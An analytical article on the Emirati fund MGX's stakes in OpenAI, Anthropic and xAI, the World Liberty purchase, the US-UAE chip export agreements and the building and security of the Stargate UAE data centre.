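MGX already owned shares in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, when it co-led the February 2026 round. It bought more in May and again at the company's stock market listing in November. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the holding had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the closing price of 19 November, as Varghese reported. The gain is on shares MGX hasn't sold, so it changes with the share price.

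MGX's Anthropic shares must have been worth more than $20 billion that day, because their value included both the gain and what MGX had paid for them. $20 billion is about 2% of Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion. The actual stake could be larger, because the $20 billion excludes what MGX paid, or smaller if the stock market valued Anthropic at far more than investors did in May. The size of the stake may eventually become public, since US rules generally require large investment managers to report their US-listed shares every quarter.

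MGX's third investment in a leading American developer was in Elon Musk's xAI. It joined xAI's $20 billion round in January 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). xAI then merged with SpaceX, so MGX's xAI shares presumably became SpaceX shares. SpaceX has since listed too, raising about $85.7 billion. In October, MGX's directors noted how quickly its revenue from renting out computing capacity was growing, Al Bayan reported.

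MGX therefore invested in three direct competitors within three months. Buying stakes in several laboratories is an understandable strategy for a fund that wants exposure to AI and can't tell which one will win. It also gives MGX, at least as a shareholder, little reason to help one laboratory at the expense of the others.

MGX has more control over some of the AI laboratories' suppliers than over the laboratories themselves. An owner of data centres can decide who gets space and on what terms, which a small shareholder in OpenAI can't. MGX, BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners and an investment partnership they belong to have bought Aligned Data Centers outright, in a deal that valued it at about $40 billion including debt, and have committed another $5 billion to expansion. In France, MGX is planning up to three gigawatts of computing capacity with the state investment bank Bpifrance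 and the AI company Mistral. Mistral will get priority access.

### Votes, seats and information

None of the announcements of these rounds mentions a board seat or special voting rights for MGX at OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. It may still have them, since private companies seldom publish their shareholder agreements, but formal control looks very unlikely. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors. Anthropic set up a trust to choose most of its board, and the trust's members hold no shares in the company. Even under ordinary rules, a holder of one or two per cent would have little say at either company.

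Information is a more realistic benefit, since large investors in private companies often receive accounts and forecasts that the public doesn't see. MGX's board reviewed revenue growth at both OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, while each was preparing for a possible listing. The directors may have seen confidential figures, but they could also have used public ones, as OpenAI had published its monthly revenue in March. If MGX does receive private accounts, they come from competing companies, and Xiao sits on the board that discusses them. G42 could then learn how badly a laboratory needs money or computing capacity before negotiating with it. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the companies haven't described any barrier that would prevent it.

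Owning shares in Anthropic gives MGX no more access to Claude than a customer has, and the public terms of these funding rounds do not provide for any transfer of technology, such as model weights or research.

### Dario Amodei's memo

Anthropic has taken Gulf money. In July 2025 Wired published a leaked message to staff in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Amodei accepted that this would probably enrich dictators and called it a real downside, but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

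His case was mainly about competition. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and argued that without some of it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He would have preferred that no laboratory take the money, but once the others had, abstaining would put Anthropic at a disadvantage without keeping the Gulf states out of AI. He wanted to sell shares with no other conditions attached. He still opposed building large data centres in the region, because that could put the hardware behind a very powerful technology in the hands of authoritarian governments.

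The decision is open to an obvious charge of hypocrisy, because Amodei had argued in public that democracies must keep their lead in AI over autocracies, and the UAE is a monarchy whose national security adviser chairs MGX. Amodei expected the charge and answered that someone can consistently want a rule for everybody and, when the rule fails, do what everybody else is doing. That is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, just as a person can favour higher taxes without volunteering to pay extra. It is a weaker defence of the decision itself, because every laboratory can make the same argument, and each one that accepts the money gives the next another reason to accept it. It also depends on the world being better off with Anthropic at the frontier, which many of the company's critics dispute.

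Amodei's claim of necessity looks weaker in hindsight. Investors ordered close to seven times the shares on offer in Anthropic's November 2026 listing, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News, so the company could have filled the offering without MGX. But Amodei was writing sixteen months earlier and couldn't have counted on that demand.

Amodei wrote that investors who might join future rounds gain some soft power, because a company that expects to need their money again will find it harder to refuse them. He proposed seeing how much Anthropic could raise without accepting other demands, and then holding firm. On this view, MGX's influence over a laboratory depends less on the size of its stake than on how soon the laboratory will need more money. Anthropic raised money from MGX three times in 2026, but it was not among the companies named at the launch of Stargate UAE, which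 is consistent with Amodei having held firm on the point he cared about most.

### OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, November 2026

OpenAI has gone much further. On 2 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled in Abu Dhabi and signed four agreements, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments*, describes:

- The Abu Dhabi government is putting its rules into a form that AI systems can read, so that OpenAI's models can help officials check permit applications. A pilot on food imports is already running, on chips inside the UAE. Officials make the final decisions.
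- Mubadala will use AI from OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to find investments and assess their risks.
- Inception42 will work with OpenAI for five years to bring its models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools.
- The fourth agreement concerns energy.

At about the same time, regional funds were reportedly discussing taking part in a new OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). The report doesn't establish that MGX was one of them, or that the money depended on the agreements. OpenAI also had ordinary commercial reasons to sign, since a government and a sovereign fund with hundreds of billions of dollars are attractive customers.

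But this is close to the situation Amodei described. Seven months after raising $122 billion, OpenAI was apparently looking for more, and the likely investors were also its customers and its partners in a one-gigawatt cluster. Mubadala, a founding partner of MGX, will now use OpenAI's models to choose investments. G42, the other founding partner, is building Stargate UAE, and its subsidiary distributes OpenAI's products. If OpenAI fell out with Tahnoon, it could lose customers, a distributor and its partner in the cluster, as well as a shareholder with a small percentage of the votes.

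## The chip agreement, the World Liberty purchase and the building of Stargate UAE, 2025 and 2026

On 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump returned to office, a company backed by Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial. Trump, his sons and the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's incoming Middle East envoy, had launched the cryptocurrency business months earlier. After the election, Witkoff had attended a crypto conference in the UAE and met Tahnoon. About a week after the trip, two companies called Aryam Investment 1 were formed, one in Delaware and one in Abu Dhabi, according to Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee.

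The sale stayed secret for a year, until The Wall Street Journal revealed it on 31 January 2026. The newspaper reported that about $187 million of the first $250 million went to Trump family entities and that the Witkoffs were to get at least $31 million. Two G42 executives, Peng Xiao and general counsel Martin Edelman, received seats on World Liberty's five-member board. Another, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while still working at G42. World Liberty has confirmed the sale, as Weiss reported in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* (2026).

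The price valued World Liberty at just over $1 billion when it had little to sell except a token. If the Witkoffs' money came from the same first payment, the two families received about 87% of it. Money that goes to existing owners doesn't fund the business, but World Liberty's spokesperson defended the deal as a private company "raising capital".

### March to May 2025

In March Trump received Tahnoon in the Oval Office. The National (2025) reported that later that week the UAE announced a framework for investing $1.4 trillion in the United States, covering AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy and manufacturing. That sum is roughly equal to all the assets Tahnoon oversees, so it makes more sense as a long-term target than as a budget. On 31 March the US committee that screens foreign investments for security risks cleared G42's stake in the chip company Cerebras.

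In May World Liberty announced that MGX would use its dollar-pegged token, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. MGX got a stake in Binance and Binance got the tokens, so summaries that call this an investment in World Liberty are wrong. World Liberty still gained a lot, because the issuer of a token like USD1 can earn interest on the dollars that back it for as long as the tokens circulate. The value of USD1 in circulation rose from $127 million to more than $2.1 billion, and Binance wallets still held over $2 billion of it that July. Senate Banking Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that a 4% yield would bring in $80 million a year, including about $30 million for the Trump family.

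The payment also created a conflict of interest on the Emirati side. Tahnoon chaired MGX, which had public money behind it, and he backed Aryam, the company that had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty. If Aryam shares in World Liberty's income from USD1, MGX's decision to pay in USD1 benefited its chairman's investment.

The chip agreement came on 15 May, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. Two days earlier his administration had withdrawn a Biden-era rule that would have capped the UAE's chip imports. The main terms are:

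- The UAE can import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until 2027, possibly extended to 2030, as summarised in Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans*.
- G42 gets one fifth, or 100,000 chips a year. The other 400,000 are for American companies and other approved buyers.
- The UAE matches its data centre spending at home with investment in American data centres.
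- Both governments tighten checks on who uses the computers, and the UAE takes measures to stop chips reaching other countries.

The chip numbers come from press reports. The U.S. Department of Commerce's official announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), gives none. It reserves the campus's computing power for big American cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers". G42's one-fifth share fit that wording only if Washington approved G42 as a provider, which it did fourteen months later.

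### Chips licensed and delivered

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, about a third of its yearly share under the agreement. This was G42's first large allocation for the campus, but it was too small to fill the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. That much power could run about 100,000 GB300s, since each uses roughly two kilowatts including its share of the server. The remaining chips would have to come from later approvals or from G42's American partners.

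The total number of chips delivered is not public. Xiao said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts online, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. This suggests that few chips had arrived by then.

US officials wanted to see how G42 used the chips. In February Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional hearing that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would let American officials check for access that broke US export rules. The State Department was more cautious after meeting Emirati officials on 26 March, saying that G42 already had a working "Regulated Technology Environment" but that the company and its US partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’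 AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for G42 altogether. The new rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), treats buyers in the UAE differently:

| Buyer | Advanced AI chips from July 2026 | End date |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | None given |
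| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence needed | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | None given |
| MGX | Licence needed; the department intends to review applications "favorably" | None given |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed, unless the department approves them | None given |

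The exemption covers a shipment only if every end user is an approved buyer, and separate bans on dangerous users and uses still apply. The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. The department called it consistent with the May 2025 agreement, so the ceiling of 500,000 may survive as an understanding between governments, but officials can no longer enforce it through licence applications. A former Commerce official told Reuters that the administration would have no more room for internal debate (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). The UAE also joined a group of favoured countries, mostly allies, and is the only member outside the multilateral export control regimes.

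G42 has to become a US company by 6 April 2027 or apply again. In September, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and that a new US-based company was another option. G42 declined to comment on the talks, according to TNW. The terms may have changed again since then, because the Commerce Department finalised another AI export rule in November (Combs, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*, 2026).

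### Whether the purchase bought the chips

The New York Times had investigated the Binance payment and the chip agreement together in September 2025, four months before the Journal revealed Aryam's contract. It reported that Larkin worked for G42 and World Liberty at the same time, but found no evidence that either deal was explicitly offered in return for the other. The Journal did not report a promise of chips in return for payment either, but its findings made the conflict of interest far more serious because they showed that a company backed by the man lobbying for the chips had directly paid the president's family just before he took office.

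World Liberty's spokesperson called any link between the sale and the administration's chip decisions "100% false". The White House said Trump's assets were in a trust that his children manage and that there were no conflicts of interest. The White House's answer is weak because it rests on who manages the assets, and one of those children, Eric Trump, co-founded World Liberty.

Democrats in Congress have pressed the matter but have had little power to get documents. They raised the purchase at the February hearing, and Senate Banking Democrats published a list of ten policy decisions that they said benefited the UAE, including the end of a securities lawsuit against Binance. After the July rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran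 war with expanded access* quoted Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove as saying the arrangement smelled like a possible "illegal pay-to-play scheme". By September 2026 there had been no official finding of improper conduct.

The argument that the UAE got the chips because of the World Liberty purchase depends mostly on timing. Tahnoon's company paid in January, Trump received him in March, and the chip agreement followed in May. The agreement also reversed years of American caution about G42. But the administration had other reasons to agree. It wanted to sell American AI systems abroad, and the UAE was promising very large investments in the United States. Helberg told the February hearing that the accusation wrongly assumed the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had.

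When the Commerce Department authorised G42's 35,000 chips in November 2025, it also allowed the Saudi company Humain to buy the same number. Humain had no known stake in World Liberty, so the Emirati investment there isn't needed to explain G42's approval. But the July 2026 rule gave the UAE a status that Saudi Arabia doesn't have. The department cited the UAE's help in the war with Iran, which had begun that February. The Journal reported that after the fighting started, Tahnoon and other Emirati officials went directly to the White House and pointed to India, which had won better trade terms after becoming a major defence partner.

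Helberg's answer is reasonable on whether the UAE would have got any chips. It is less useful on how many, how soon, and whether they would have gone to G42 directly instead of through Microsoft, as in 2024. A payment could have influenced those terms without anyone saying it was part of an exchange. The public evidence establishes a serious conflict of interest but not a bribe, and determining whether there was one would probably require internal White House and Emirati communications.

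### Who owns and pays for Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is due to cost $30 billion, but the partners have not explained how they will split the cost. Varghese reports in *New update on Stargate UAE* that Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, is developing the cluster. MGX's first fund also holds a stake in Khazna, so pension funds and other outside investors may be paying for a small part of the project. G42 is building the project but does not necessarily hold the land.

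The research group Epoch AI says in *OpenAI Stargate UAE* that G42 "likely" owns the site's chips and OpenAI will use them. It puts the capital cost of the first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion and of the full gigawatt at $37.9 billion, somewhat above the usual $30 billion. Chips are the most expensive part of a modern AI data centre, so if G42 does own them, it will carry most of the cost and presumably recover it by charging OpenAI for computing power.

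If the matching promise works dollar for dollar, spending $30 billion in Abu Dhabi would require spending another $30 billion in the United States. MGX's purchases of American data centres could count towards that, even though the Stargate Project, which MGX agreed to fund, stalled.

G42's exemption ends in April 2027, but Epoch AI doesn't expect the full gigawatt until about January 2028. Most of the chips would therefore arrive after the exemption ends, which could complicate G42's ownership of them. Oracle or OpenAI could own the later chips instead, since their approval has no end date. That would be simpler than turning G42, an Emirati national champion, into an American company, but it would leave G42 with much less of the cluster.

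### Computing power under Tahnoon

Supporters of the agreement argue that it ties the UAE to American technology. The campus will run on American chips under American operators, and G42 has already removed its Huawei equipment. Every new generation of chips will require the US government's approval. The site also gives American companies a base within 3,200 kilometres of nearly half the world's population, and a Chinese supplier might otherwise have won the business.

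Washington's leverage weakened in July 2026. Under a licence system, officials can stop a shipment by not approving it. Now, to stop one, they have to withdraw a privilege from an ally that has helped in a war and whose investments American companies want. The April 2027 deadline preserves some of this leverage over G42, but it doesn't affect chips that Emirati government agencies buy for themselves.

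One objection to the campus is its power use, which at full capacity could equal a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Another is that Tahnoon is responsible for national security and also chairs the company that builds and probably owns the cluster. Voters cannot remove him, and the country has no independent parliament that could find out what the government uses the computers for. Emirati intelligence has tracked journalists and dissidents, and capable AI would make that work much cheaper.

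Critics also worry about theft. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that being a good partner on Iran didn't necessarily mean the UAE could keep a data centre secure. Monitoring can help, since investigators can trace who logged in and where data went, but it would help less if the threat came from the building's owner. In a serious dispute, Emirati forces could take control of the site, and the American operators could do little on the spot to stop them.

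If the UAE seized the cluster, it would lose software support, replacement parts and any hope of new chips, so a seizure is unlikely in ordinary times. The risk of domestic misuse is harder to dismiss, because it requires no break with Washington. The export rules are mainly meant to keep technology from China and other adversaries, and American officials may not object strongly if an ally uses approved chips to watch its own residents. OpenAI and Oracle could refuse such work on the computers they run at Stargate UAE, which is a partial safeguard, but they would have no say over a separate government system.

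### Iran's threat and the first 200 megawatts

When Stargate UAE was announced, most of the debate was about whether its technology would leak. The war with Iran raised concerns about the safety of the buildings. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The map seems to have been accurate, since two sources told Reuters that the cluster is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops and which Iran has targeted in the war.

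Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (11 September 2026) reported that the Emirates were quietly redesigning the five-gigawatt campus. Four of its six sources expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single ten-square-mile site. Officials were considering underground buildings, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The redesign also included missile and drone interceptors and jamming equipment. Stargate UAE itself was expected to stay where it was, with some added protection.

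G42 replied that work on the campus was "progressing as planned" and that its details were under continuous review to meet security and resilience standards. This is consistent with the report, because the first phase can go ahead on schedule while planners move the other four gigawatts, and a "continuous review" could include moving them. Reuters could not determine how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how it would affect costs and dates. Spreading out the sites would make it harder to destroy everything in one attack, but each site would need its own power, cooling and air defence, and American inspectors would have more places to check.

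The opening date for Stargate UAE's first phase has slipped within 2026. In December 2025, Kamel's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) gave that quarter as the due date for the first 200 megawatts. By June 2026 the target was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) described the capacity as still to come.

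On 18 November Epoch AI listed the site as under construction, with no computing capacity running, and projected 200 megawatts for December. But its latest satellite image was a year old and showed two partly built halls. Epoch AI based the December date on the pace of construction at a similar data centre in Ajman, which was more than a year late. As of early December 2026 there is no public confirmation that any of Stargate UAE is operating.
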